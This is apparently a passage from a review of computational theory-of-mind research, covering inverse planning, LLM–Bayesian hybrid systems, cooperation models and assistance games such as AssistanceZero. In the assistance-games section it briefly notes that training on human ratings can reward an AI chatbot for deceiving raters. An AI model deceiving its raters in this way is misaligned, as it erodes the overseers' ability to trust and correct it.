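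GPT-4V's accuracy was 4% when someone had opened a container and closed it without taking anything. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model assumed the goal had to be something in the container. But a person who wanted one of those things would have taken it, so the observer should conclude that the goal is something else.

### Using a small model to guide a large one

A small model is cheap to fine-tune but knows less about the world than a large one. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* combines the two by measuring how fine-tuning changed the small model and applying the same change to a large model:

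P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_small, tuned(action) / P_small, untuned(action)

Suppose the large model predicts that someone looking for wine is equally likely to open a cabinet or a basket. Fine-tuning has raised the small model's probability for the cabinet from 0.4 to 0.8, which multiplies the odds in favour of the cabinet by six, from 2:3 to 4:1. Multiplying the large model's even odds by the same factor gives 6:1, so its probability for the cabinet rises to 0.86 without any fine-tuning of the large model.

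The system takes the same inputs as BIP-ALM and compares hypotheses the same way. With the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the large model and an 8-billion-parameter version as the guide, it scored 81.3% on MMToM-QA in 2025. Without guidance, the large model scored 69.4% inside the same Bayesian procedure. The small model scored 65.2% before fine-tuning and 75.7% after. About 10 of the 16 points between the untuned small model and the full system therefore came from fine-tuning on simulated households, and the rest came from adding the large model.

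Guidance helped most on questions about closed containers, where it raised the large model's accuracy from 21% to about 76%. The full system also scored around 80% in five new settings, including a medieval castle and outer space. But fine-tuning a large model directly can work nearly as well. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 80.2% after direct fine-tuning and 82.0% with guidance. The gap was larger for Llama 3.1 of the same size, which scored 71.9% after direct fine-tuning and 79.4% with guidance. The paper attributes this larger gap to the difficulty of finding good training settings for large models.

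### Choosing which mental states to model

These two systems always use the same variables, a single person's goal and belief. Some questions need other variables, such as what one person thinks another believes. *AutoToM*, first released in February 2025, chooses the variables for each question. Its input is a written story or a video converted to text. A language model (GPT-4o in the tests) proposes values for each variable and estimates every probability.

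In one story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she begins arranging them into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM's first model contains the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. These variables don't make clear whether she noticed the damage, so the model assigns each answer a probability of 0.50.

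AutoToM then decides whether this model is good enough:

utility = −entropy of the answer − cost of the hidden variables

Even odds have an entropy of 0.693, and the penalty for the two hidden variables, observation and belief, is 0.04. The utility is therefore −0.733, which is below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM adds Kavya's action and her goal to the model. Suppose GPT-4o estimates that someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would use these roses with probability 0.9 if she thought they were fresh and 0.1 if she thought they were damaged. The probability that Kavya thinks they are fresh then rises to 0.9. If including her goal as a hidden variable adds 0.02 to the penalty, the utility rises to −0.39, which is above the threshold, and the search can stop. In a longer story, AutoToM could also add earlier events one at a time.

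The utility measures confidence in an answer, not whether the answer is right. In this example, even the first model would have passed if either answer had reached about 0.64. An estimate that strongly favours the wrong answer can therefore end the search early.

The table gives the February 2025 scores, as percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | AutoToM | GPT-4o alone | Gemini 2.0 Pro alone |
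|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi (false-belief stories) | 88.3 | 77.0 | 71.9 |
| BigToM (everyday stories like Kavya's) | 86.9 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
| MMToM-QA (searching a home) | 75.5 | 44.0 | 50.8 |
| MuMA-ToM (interactions between people) | 81.4 | 63.6 | 62.2 |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 72.5 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| Average | 80.9 | 63.4 | 65.8 |

AutoToM had almost no advantage over Gemini on short everyday stories but a large one on long household searches. Choosing the variables by hand raised the average accuracy only to 82.7%, so automatic selection lost little. Including every event in the story made the answers less accurate, because irrelevant events affected the estimates.

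### Writing the planner's model on the spot

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extends NIPE's approach to pictures. In the paper's system, LIRAS, Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the instructions and writes the rules of the environment in PDDL. It also describes the actor's possible goals, rewards and costs, along with its beliefs unless the actor can see everything. Gemini then reads each video frame one grid square at a time, and an extended version of SIPS infers the actor's mental states.

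The tests included the food-truck scenes, an astronaut choosing routes and packages on an alien planet, and mazes in which a player uses keys to reach a gem. Some mazes differed only in their written rules. In one layout, the player heads for a blue key in the top right. When each key worked only once, people and LIRAS favoured gem B, since a player who wanted another gem would have taken a nearer key. When keys were reusable, the blue key could open both doors on the way to gem A, and people and LIRAS rated A and B about equally likely. The language models working alone still favoured B when keys were reusable.

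The table shows correlations with people's average judgments. In the last column, Gemini writes the same model of the situation but then answers the question without the Bayesian step.

| Judgment | LIRAS | o3 alone | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | LIRAS without inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
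| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Gems: ordinary keys | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Gems: keys of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.12 | −0.11 |
| Gems: two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

Gemini could write a usable model of the situation but couldn't reliably draw the right conclusions from it. This is the best evidence here that the Bayesian step matters, though it comes from a small and fairly weak language model.

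The results for LIRAS and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2025, are much closer than the paper suggests by claiming that LIRAS outperforms other models in every domain. o3 scored slightly higher on three of the nine judgments, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the gem mazes, the average correlation with human judgments was 0.76 for LIRAS and 0.72 for o3. The correlation between two halves of the human participants was only 0.73 to 0.80, so neither system had much room to improve.

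LIRAS did clearly better on most of the food-truck and astronaut judgments. But the hand-built BToM model had reached 0.91 for desires on nearly the same food-truck scenes in 2017, compared with 0.75 for LIRAS. Automating the model-building seems to have made these desire inferences somewhat less accurate.

### How much the Bayesian step still adds

MMToM-QA provides the longest series of comparisons. All the scores below are percentages, and the year is when the researchers published them.

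| System | Year | Text only | Text and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2024 | 82.5 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V with video) | 2024 | 48.0 | 44.0 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 2024 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | – | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2025 | – | 50.8 |
| o3-mini | 2025 | 55.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 61.5 | – |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 2025 | – | 75.5 |
| Guided Llama 3.1 (405B) | 2025 | 77.8 | 81.3 |

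Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, narrowed the gap on text. GPT-4 had trailed BIP-ALM by over 22 points, while DeepSeek-R1 trailed the newer guided system by about 16. The comparison somewhat favours the hybrid systems, since both were trained on behaviour from the simulator used in the test.

AutoToM had no such practice, and its lead also seems to have shrunk. According to a third-party summary of the later version of the paper, AutoToM averaged 82.4% on the five benchmarks, compared with 73.9% for o3-mini and 63.4% for GPT-4o. Its lead over o3-mini, a reasoning model, was therefore under 9 points, less than half its 19-point lead over GPT-4o. The general models in all these comparisons date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have appeared since, so the remaining gaps may now be smaller or gone.

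A hybrid could still be useful even if a general model matched its accuracy, because users can inspect the hybrid's candidate goals and the probability of each action, then change a rule and run the inference again. A general model's written explanation is a weaker check. When Ying and colleagues asked o3 to justify its answers about the mazes, they found factual errors and illogical statements even where the answers resembled people's.

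### Errors that Bayes' rule cannot correct

Being able to inspect a hybrid matters because it can reason correctly from a mistaken description and still reach the wrong answer. Suppose the translator swaps the silver and bronze trophies in Alice's story. The code runs, the planner finds the best routes, and the posterior gives silver a probability of 0.79, which bronze should have had. NIPE and LIRAS both reject invalid code, but those checks would miss this error because the code is valid.

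An observer could allow for such mistakes by averaging over several translations. If there were a 10% chance of a swap, the probability of bronze would fall from 0.79 to 0.73. NIPE and LIRAS each used one valid translation per story because the translations varied little in their tests. But those tests stated the rules explicitly, and ordinary descriptions omit much more. Averaging also would not help if the translator made the same mistake every time.

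Pictures are harder to translate than text. LIRAS tried to test AutoToM on its own scenes by having Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o describe the images in words, but the descriptions were so often wrong or incomplete that the later reasoning was unreliable. LIRAS avoids this problem by reading each image one square at a time, which works only for grids.

When a language model also supplies the likelihoods, small errors can build up. The videos in MMToM-QA show an average of 36 actions. If the likelihood ratio favouring one goal is 10% too high at each action, the odds for that goal end up 1.1³⁶, or about 31, times too high. Random errors would partly cancel out instead of compounding like this. Two-choice questions can't reveal this overconfidence, because a system gets the same credit for a probability of 0.51 as for 0.99. Correlations with human ratings are more informative, but they can also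 fail to reveal it.

*AutoToM* reports that its estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. Similar hypotheses can also distort the prior. If the language model lists "the roses are fresh", "the roses are in perfect condition" and "the roses are damaged" as Kavya's possible beliefs, and the observer gives each an equal prior, the observer starts with a two-thirds probability that Kavya thinks the roses are fine.

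The opposite problem occurs when the language model fails to list a possibility. Most of these benchmarks supply the possible answers, so the problem doesn't show up in their results. Even if the right goal is on the list, a missing *action* can mislead the observer, because the softmax rule compares what the actor did with what else it could have done.

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, use a language model to generate these alternatives. It lists what people in a short story could have done instead, then scores each action for how well it meets their desire, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes them to each other. An inverse planner uses the scores to infer their desires, their physical surroundings or how close they are. In the model, closeness reduces the discomfort of actions such as biting from the same burrito:

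discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Here γ controls how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. Suppose two people share a burrito this way. Eating is worth 6 to them, fetching a knife subtracts 2, and sharing bites has a risk of 4. They are equally likely to be close (intimacy 0.9) or formal (0.1), and β and γ are both 1. If their alternatives were to fetch the knife or go without food, the probability that they are close rises to 0.83. If the language model omits the knife, the probability is only 0.52, because the one remaining alternative is going hungry, which even a formal pair would rarely choose.

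Chen and colleagues tested this approach in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants and report that the model captured people's inferences about desires, surroundings and relationships. The experiments are a useful step beyond mazes because nobody had to list the possible actions in advance.

Most of the other evidence comes from simpler behaviour. A program generated the household activities in the main MMToM-QA test, and the test's answer key assumes that people look for what they want and take it when they find it. An inverse planner makes much the same assumption, so the benchmark can't show how well the planner would infer the goals of someone who forgets what she came for or opens cupboards out of habit.

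Jin and colleagues also built a smaller test from real people's behaviour, with 120 questions about 40 videos in two new apartments, and report that BIP-ALM generalised to it. But only three people produced the videos, by steering a character towards goals the researchers had assigned. The test therefore measures how people search more than how well a model can infer the confused or changing motives they often have at home.

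## Inferring whether agents care about each other

A person who carries a stranger's suitcase upstairs gets tired and gains nothing for herself. An observer who considers only her own costs and rewards can't explain why she did it. The explanation is simple if her utility function includes the stranger's:

U_i = own payoff + w × U_j

Here i is the actor, j is the other agent, and the actor's own payoff is its rewards minus its costs. The weight w measures how much the actor cares about the other agent. An actor with a positive w helps when helping isn't too costly, an actor with a w of zero is indifferent, and an actor with a negative w will make an effort to hinder the other agent. Designers can give an assistant a positive w, but an observer has to infer w for most agents.

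If both agents care about each other, the formula becomes circular, because each utility depends on the other. When both agents have w = 0.5 and their payoffs are 4 and 0, the utilities are 5.33 and 2.67, but when both have w = 1, there is no solution. Researchers usually avoid this problem by letting only one agent care about the other, or by applying the weight to the other agent's payoff instead of its whole utility.

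### The same push can help or hinder

An observer can't infer w without some idea of what the other agent wants. Suppose a small agent stands midway between goal A in the east and goal B in the west. A large agent knows which goal the small agent wants and can push it one square either way, but each push reduces the large agent's own reward by 1. A push to the east moves the small agent one step closer to its goal if it wants A and one step farther away if it wants B.

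The table gives the probability of each attitude at β = 1. The three attitudes have equal priors, as do Small's two goals. Large can also do nothing, which has no cost.

| What the observer sees | Helping (w = 2) | Indifferent (w = 0) | Hindering (w = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pushes Small east | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Small steps east, then Large pushes it east | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Small steps west, then Large pushes it east | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

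The push alone suggests that Large isn't indifferent, since an indifferent agent would rarely push. But the observer can't tell whether Large is helping or hindering until Small's own movement gives some evidence of Small's goal. Conversely, if the observer already knows that Large is a helper, the push alone raises to 0.98 the probability that Small wants A.

### Judging help and hindrance in a maze

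Ullman and colleagues tested this account with 20 adults and 24 animated scenarios. A Large and a Small agent moved around a maze containing a flower and a tree, and half of the scenarios also had a boulder that Large could move. Small always wanted the flower or the tree. Large might want either object too, or might want to help or hinder Small. Participants chose among these four possibilities at four points in each scenario, so each person made 96 judgments.

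The scenarios included many kinds of help, such as pushing Small towards its goal, clearing the boulder from its path or moving aside. In the model, these actions all raise Small's expected reward. The researchers compared the model with a regression on ten visual cues, such as Large's distance from Small and whether that distance was shrinking. The table shows each model's correlation with people's judgments.

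| Large's goal | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All four | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The overall difference between the two models is small. The cue-based model was better at identifying which object Large wanted, and it matched inverse planning at detecting that Large had *some* social goal. It was much worse at telling help from hindrance, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.73 for inverse planning. In one scenario, Large stepped off the flower and blocked Small's path. People and the inverse planner quickly inferred that Large was hindering Small, but the cue-based model was still inconclusive eight frames later.

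The cue-based model also transferred badly. When the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a boulder, its correlation on scenarios with one was only 0.42. However, they didn't test the inverse planner in the same way, and they had chosen its parameter range to fit the scenarios, so the comparison between the two models is less fair than it seems.

People's judgements differed from the inverse planner's inferences when Small was already close to the flower and Large pushed it one step nearer, then walked off to the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping. Under the model it was not, because Small could easily have reached the flower alone and Large could have saved its effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that people help others towards goals they are unlikely to reach, which this model doesn't predict. Both cases suggest that people sometimes value helping beyond its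 effect on the result.

Even babies seem to tell helpers from hinderers. In *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) argue from experiments with 10-month-olds and a Bayesian model that babies do this by considering what each agent wants and knows.

### Fairness, reputation and emotion

A single weight on another person's welfare is too simple to describe someone who would gladly share a prize but hates to be cheated out of one. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) studied how observers interpret such motives in a British game show where two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

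Their model gives players a dislike of getting more than the other person, with strength a, and a dislike of getting less, with strength b. In its simplest form, it makes the utility of a player who is ahead:

own money − a × (own money − other's money) = (1 − a) × own money + a × other's money

A player who is ahead therefore puts a positive weight on the other player's money. The same steps give a weight of −b for a player who is behind, so the same person can be generous when ahead and resentful when behind.

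Suppose the pot is $100. A player who expects the other to split gets a utility of 50 from splitting and 100 − 100a from stealing, so she splits only if a is above 0.5. If she expects the other to steal, she gets −100b from splitting and 0 from stealing, so she has no reason to split. If she splits, then, it is evidence both that she dislikes taking more than her share and that she trusts the other player. Observers in the study drew both conclusions from a single choice.

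A player may also care what the television audience thinks of her. The full model includes three reputation motives, which depend on what she expects viewers to infer about her from each choice. A player who splits could be fair or could want to look fair. One choice isn't enough to tell which, so the model returns a range of possible combinations of motives, as it does for beliefs and desires.

Houlihan and colleagues then used these inferred motives to predict emotions. For each motive, the model calculates how well the outcome satisfied the player, how far it differed from what she expected, and how it would have changed if either player had chosen differently. A function fitted to the answers of 554 observers converts these values into ratings of 20 emotions. For example, the model predicts envy in a player who splits and loses everything, and guilt in one who steals from a player who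 split.

Another 1,512 observers predicted the emotions of 20 particular players, each shown with a photograph and a short description. The table shows how closely three versions of the model matched these predictions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column measures agreement only on how the predictions for a particular player differed from those for an unspecified player.

| Model | All emotion ratings | Differences between players |
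|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Motives not updated after the player's choice | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Money as the only motive | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Inverse planning looks like a modest improvement in the first column, since the outcome alone reveals a good deal about how a player will feel. The second column is more informative. Observers thought that a software engineer who split and lost would feel more envy than a city councilman in the same position, because they assumed that the engineer cared more about not being taken advantage of. Only the full model captured much of this variation. However, the study measured agreement with observers and did not ask the players how they felt. The observers' assumptions about engineers and councilmen may be wrong.

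### What a relationship adds

Two colleagues may care a great deal about each other's success and still feel awkward sharing a fork. Chen and colleagues therefore treat intimacy as separate from w, as a feature of the situation like the height of a wall. The burrito example came from their model.

Their six experiments used short stories in which a pair either went without something (usually food), made an effort to avoid close contact, or accepted the contact. Some participants knew the pair's relationship and judged how much the pair wanted the food. Others knew how much the pair wanted it and judged how formal or intimate the relationship was. The last two experiments replaced food with things like earbuds, a shared blanket and private information.

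| What participants judged | Participants | Model's correlation with people | Correlation between two halves of the participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for food | 718 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| Relationship, from sharing food | 359 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Desire or relationship, without food | 477 | 0.988 | 0.996 |

In four of the six experiments, participants also judged the physical surroundings, such as whether a knife was within reach. When a formal pair bit from the same burrito, participants inferred that the knife was probably far away.

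In the previous section's burrito example, fetching a knife lowered the pair's utility by 2, and biting from the same burrito raised the probability that they were close from 0.5 to 0.83. If fetching the knife lowers their utility by 5 instead, the probability rises only to 0.57, because even a formal pair might then put up with the discomfort of sharing. People likewise inferred less intimacy when a knife was harder to get, and also when the pair badly wanted the food.

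Chen and colleagues compared the model with two simpler ones. A standard inverse planner without discomfort couldn't infer relationships, and a model with discomfort alone couldn't infer desires. These failures were inevitable because each model lacked the variable it was supposed to infer. The discomfort-only model's predictions about relationships are a better test. It correctly predicted that sharing suggests intimacy, but not that sharing is weaker evidence of intimacy when there is another good reason to share.

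The correlations are for averages over 16 stories, which hide a lot of disagreement about individual stories. For judgments about relationships and surroundings, the correlations also depend on an adjustment that the researchers added after seeing where the original model went wrong. However, weights fitted only to the food stories predicted the other stories almost as well, with a correlation of 0.977. All the participants lived in the United States, and what counts as intimate varies between cultures. The model also treats each pair as one planner with a shared view of the relationship, so it can't represent someone who shares a burrito reluctantly.

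### Working out who is doing what

Agents who want the same result can still get in each other's way, for example when two cooks both go to chop the tomatoes and nobody fetches the plates. *Too many cooks* (2020) addresses this with *Bayesian Delegation*, in which each cook keeps a probability for every way of assigning the subtasks and updates these probabilities by inverse planning.

With two cooks and two subtasks, there are four assignments, including two in which both cooks do the same subtask. Suppose the first cook considers all four equally likely, then sees the second take a step that has a probability of 0.881 if she is going for the tomatoes and 0.119 if she is going for the plates. The probability that she is going for the tomatoes rises from 0.5 to 0.881, so the first cook can fetch the plates without either of them speaking.

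In simulated kitchens, Bayesian Delegation finished recipes in fewer steps, and with less shuffling about, than four alternatives:

- cooks who began with no preference among the assignments but did update;
- cooks who never updated their initial guess;
- cooks who assumed that two people never share a subtask;
- cooks who did whatever they could finish soonest, regardless of the others.

The second comparison is the most relevant here because those cooks began with the same guesses and differed only in ignoring what the others did. The cooks in this problem all want the meal to succeed, but in many situations an agent has to find out whether the other agent wants to cooperate at all.

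### Caring about those who care back

People can quickly infer whether agents care about each other. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* describes experiments in which anonymous pairs moved around a grid to score points. Players could infer from one ambiguous movement whether the other meant to cooperate or compete, and they responded in kind even when the next game was different.

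Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that works this way, the *Bayesian Reciprocator*. With one other player, its utility is:

U_i = R_i + B_ij × R_j

R_i and R_j are the two players' payoffs, and B_ij is agent i's estimate of the probability that j is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. Agent i therefore infers how much weight to give j's payoff. The other types it considers include a selfish type, which gives the other player's payoff a weight of 0, and an altruistic type, which gives it a weight of 1. Agent i starts with a probability of 0.5 that a stranger is a Reciprocator and divides the rest among the other types.

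In one of the paper's games, a player can pay 1 to give the other 3, or keep the money. A Reciprocator gives if 3 × B_ij is more than 1, so the probability B_ij must be above one-third, and it will give to a stranger. Suppose Bob is a Reciprocator, and each player does the opposite of what it intends 5% of the time. The table shows what Bob concludes from one choice by Alice.

| What Alice does | Selfish | Altruistic | Reciprocator | Bob's next choice |
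|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps, moving first | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.09 | Keep |
| Keeps, after Bob kept | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.66 | Give |
| Gives, moving first | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.66 | Give |
| Gives, after Bob kept | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.09 | Keep |

If Alice keeps the money at the start, she is probably selfish, but if she keeps it after Bob has kept it himself, perhaps by accident, she may only be responding to him. To distinguish these cases, Bob has to estimate what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. The program avoids this regress by assuming that both players saw the same events and know that they did, so it can use one shared set of beliefs for both.

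In the last row, Bob, a Reciprocator, stops caring about Alice's payoff and keeps the money once he thinks she is generous to everyone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Reciprocator a "parochial cooperator" because it values only players of its own type.

### How the Reciprocator fares

The researchers tested it in simulated evolution, in which players were more likely to copy types that earned more. In the first tests, the number of options, the costs and the benefits changed with every interaction. Standard strategies such as tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move, can't play these games because no action is labeled "cooperate". The rivals were therefore mainly selfish and altruistic players.

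When pairs played at least three rounds together in private, the Reciprocator became the most common type. In nine-round games, it outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of actions were mistakes. It also succeeded when players met only once, if enough others were watching. Altruists were easier to recognise when actions were public, because they kept giving to players everyone knew to be selfish.

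The second set of tests used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The Reciprocator faced tit-for-tat, strategies that always cooperate or always defect, and several others designed for this game. Without the Reciprocator, the most successful cooperative strategy was *win-stay-lose-shift* when players moved at the same time and *Forgiver* when they took turns. Both lost to constant defection under most conditions. When the Reciprocator was included, it was the most common type in both versions for nearly all the settings tested, and cooperation survived at higher error rates and with smaller benefits from cooperating.

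The Reciprocator's advantage comes largely from using the whole history of play. The other cooperative strategies broke down once more than 10% of actions were errors, while the Reciprocator coped with two to three times as many. If Bob is 99% sure that Alice is a Reciprocator and thinks that otherwise she is selfish, one unexplained refusal lowers his estimate only to 84%, and he keeps giving. The same refusal at their first meeting would end his cooperation.

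### Where it can be exploited or mistaken

A Reciprocator gives to strangers, so a selfish player can profit from the first round and move on. This is why selfish players won when pairs met only once or twice in private. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection also won in the shortest games and in those with the most errors.

Mistakes in observing an action do more damage than mistakes in performing it. If Alice gives by accident, everyone sees the same accident and updates their beliefs in the same way. If one onlooker misperceives her action, his beliefs diverge from the others', but he still assumes they saw what he saw. He may then punish someone for reasons nobody else understands. When everyone was watching, selfish players took over once 7.5% of observations were wrong. Tracking who saw what can also take a lot of computation. With ten players and partly public events, the program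 may need a separate set of beliefs for each of up to 1,024 groups of observers.

The Reciprocator had an important advantage in the simulations, because its list of possible types included every type of player in the tournament. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that its behaviour is a signal that nobody can fake without adopting the same strategy, and that an impostor would reveal itself after a few defections. That holds for impostors who defect early and often, but a player could cooperate through many low-stakes rounds and defect once when the stakes are high. The Reciprocator would then detect the impostor only after the loss.

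## Helping an actor whose goal is uncertain

An observer that cares about an actor often has to decide what to do before it is sure what the actor wants. A *helper* is an observer that can also act. The standard decision rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility for the actor, averaged over the posterior on goals:

value of a = Σ P(g | past actions) × U(a, g)

Here a is something the helper could do, and U(a, g) is how much it would be worth to an actor with goal g.

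In the example of the actor on the line, A is to the east, B is to the west and β = 1. A helper can open a door to A, but doing so locks the way to B. Opening the door is worth 4 if the actor wants A and −6 if the actor wants B, and doing nothing is worth 0. After the actor takes one step east, the probability that the actor wants A is 0.881, so opening the door has an expected value of 4 × 0.881 − 6 × 0.119, or 2.81. The helper should open it whenever that probability is above 0.6.

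A simpler rule is to pick the most probable goal and act as if it were certain. This gives the same answer here, but not always. If the helper had started with a prior of 0.15 for A, one step east would raise the probability to 0.57. A would then be the most probable goal, but opening the door would be worth −0.34. A helper following the simpler rule would also miss actions that are fairly good for every goal. An action worth 3 to the actor under either goal would be better than opening the door immediately, even if it were not the best choice for either goal.

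### What it is worth to watch or ask first

The helper can also wait for the actor's next step. With probability 0.79 the actor steps east again, which raises the probability of A to 0.982 and makes opening the door worth 3.82. With probability 0.21 it steps west, the probability of A falls to 0.5, and the helper leaves the door shut. Waiting is therefore worth 0.79 × 3.82, or 3.02. That is 0.21 more than opening the door now, so waiting is better if the actor loses less than about 0.21 from the delay.

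Waiting helps only if the actor steps west, since after a step east the helper opens the door anyway. If the penalty for a wrong opening were only 0.5, the helper would open the door even after a step west, and waiting would gain nothing. If the penalty were 40, opening the door now would be worth −1.24 despite the 88% chance of being right, while watching one more step would be worth about 2.5.

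Asking the actor about its goal can reveal more than watching it take another step. If the actor answers truthfully, the helper opens the door only when the goal is A, which has an expected value of 4 × 0.881, or 3.52. Suppose a question lowers the actor's utility by 0.3 and a delay lowers it by 0.1. Asking is then worth 3.22, compared with 2.92 for watching and 2.81 for opening the door at once. A helper that treats the most probable goal as certain would never ask, because it would expect to learn nothing from the answer.

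### Assistance games

An *assistance game* builds this uncertainty into the helper's objective. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on parameters that only the person knows at the start. The idea is also called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, after the 2016 paper of that title.

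The assistant's reward depends on what the person really wants, so asking a question or pausing is worthwhile whenever the improvement in later help outweighs the interruption or delay. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots to produce responses that people rate highly. A rater can mistake an unhelpful response for a good one, so that method can reward deception. It also tends to discourage clarifying questions, because it usually rewards one response at a time.

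The person has a reason to change her behaviour too. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the actor behaves as if nobody were watching. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the 2016 work proved this is not the best strategy in an assistance game, where the person may do better by actively teaching. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found such teaching in the solutions to larger games. The simulated person chose actions that made her goal clear, and the robot received more reward by interpreting them as lessons.

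*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) points out that finding the best pair of strategies in these games is intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. It describes earlier algorithms, including AssistanceZero, as effective in tests but not guaranteed to learn to play optimally.

### Helping someone build a house

Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistance games in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. Both gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each incorrect block. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier studies had used fewer than 20.

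A standard reinforcement-learning method failed almost completely. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build hardly anything. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses both predictions to plan. Using a trained network to make these predictions is a form of amortised inference.

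The table compares AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation, using a simulated person and houses that were not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

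Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others.

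The advantage over imitation is less conclusive than the ratings suggest, because the imitation-trained assistant learned expert help from only nine recorded sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to the game.

### Helping around the house

In *Watch-And-Help*, an earlier test of household helpers, the helper watches a recording of someone doing a chore, infers the goal, and then helps with the same chore in a different home. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) makes the task more realistic by removing the recording. In its version, *Online Watch-And-Help*, the helper has to infer the goal while the chore is under way. The five kinds of chore include 661 possible goals, and the helper may be unsure which objects the actor needs, how many, or where they go.

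Their system, NOPA, uses a neural network to propose 20 goals and inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the actor's behaviour. It then scores each small task it could do:

value = probability the task is needed × steps saved − helper's steps − disturbance to the home

Suppose fetching a plate would take the actor 30 steps and the helper 10, and 16 of the 20 guesses include the plate. Ignoring disturbance, fetching it scores 0.8 × 20 − 10, or 6. A wine glass at the same distance that appears in only 8 guesses scores −2, so the helper doesn't fetch it. When NOPA has inferred that the actor needs plates but not which table they are for, it can hand them to the actor instead of guessing the table.

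Puig and colleagues report that NOPA saved more time than a helper that planned for the most probable goal, especially when the network had less training data. NOPA also beat a helper that did whatever would be useful for the most goals, without inferring the actor's goal. The three helpers they tested with real people ranked in the same order, though only ten people took part.

*MindZero* directly tests whether it helps to consider several possible goals at once. Its language model proposes goals and earns a reward when they make the observed actions probable. A penalty for implausible goals stops it from listing every object in the house, and a bonus for spreading probability across goals discourages early overconfidence. On Online Watch-And-Help, the best version sped up the chores by 19.1%, compared with 10.3% for a version that proposed only one goal and 5.2% for a version without the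 bonus. The versions also differed in training, so the gap between 19.1% and 10.3% is not due only to a better decision rule.

General language models sped up the same chores when they answered without extended reasoning, by 17.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 9.4% for GPT-5.2. But in a simpler grid world, neither gave any speedup, because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. With 12 human participants, the speedup was 19.7% for MindZero and 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, a difference that was not statistically significant.

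Some people need help because they can't do something themselves, so the helper in *Smart Help* (2024) infers both the actor's goal and its abilities, including how high it can reach and how much it can lift. For example, two people may both want a cup from the top shelf, but only one may need help reaching it.

### Combining actions with instructions

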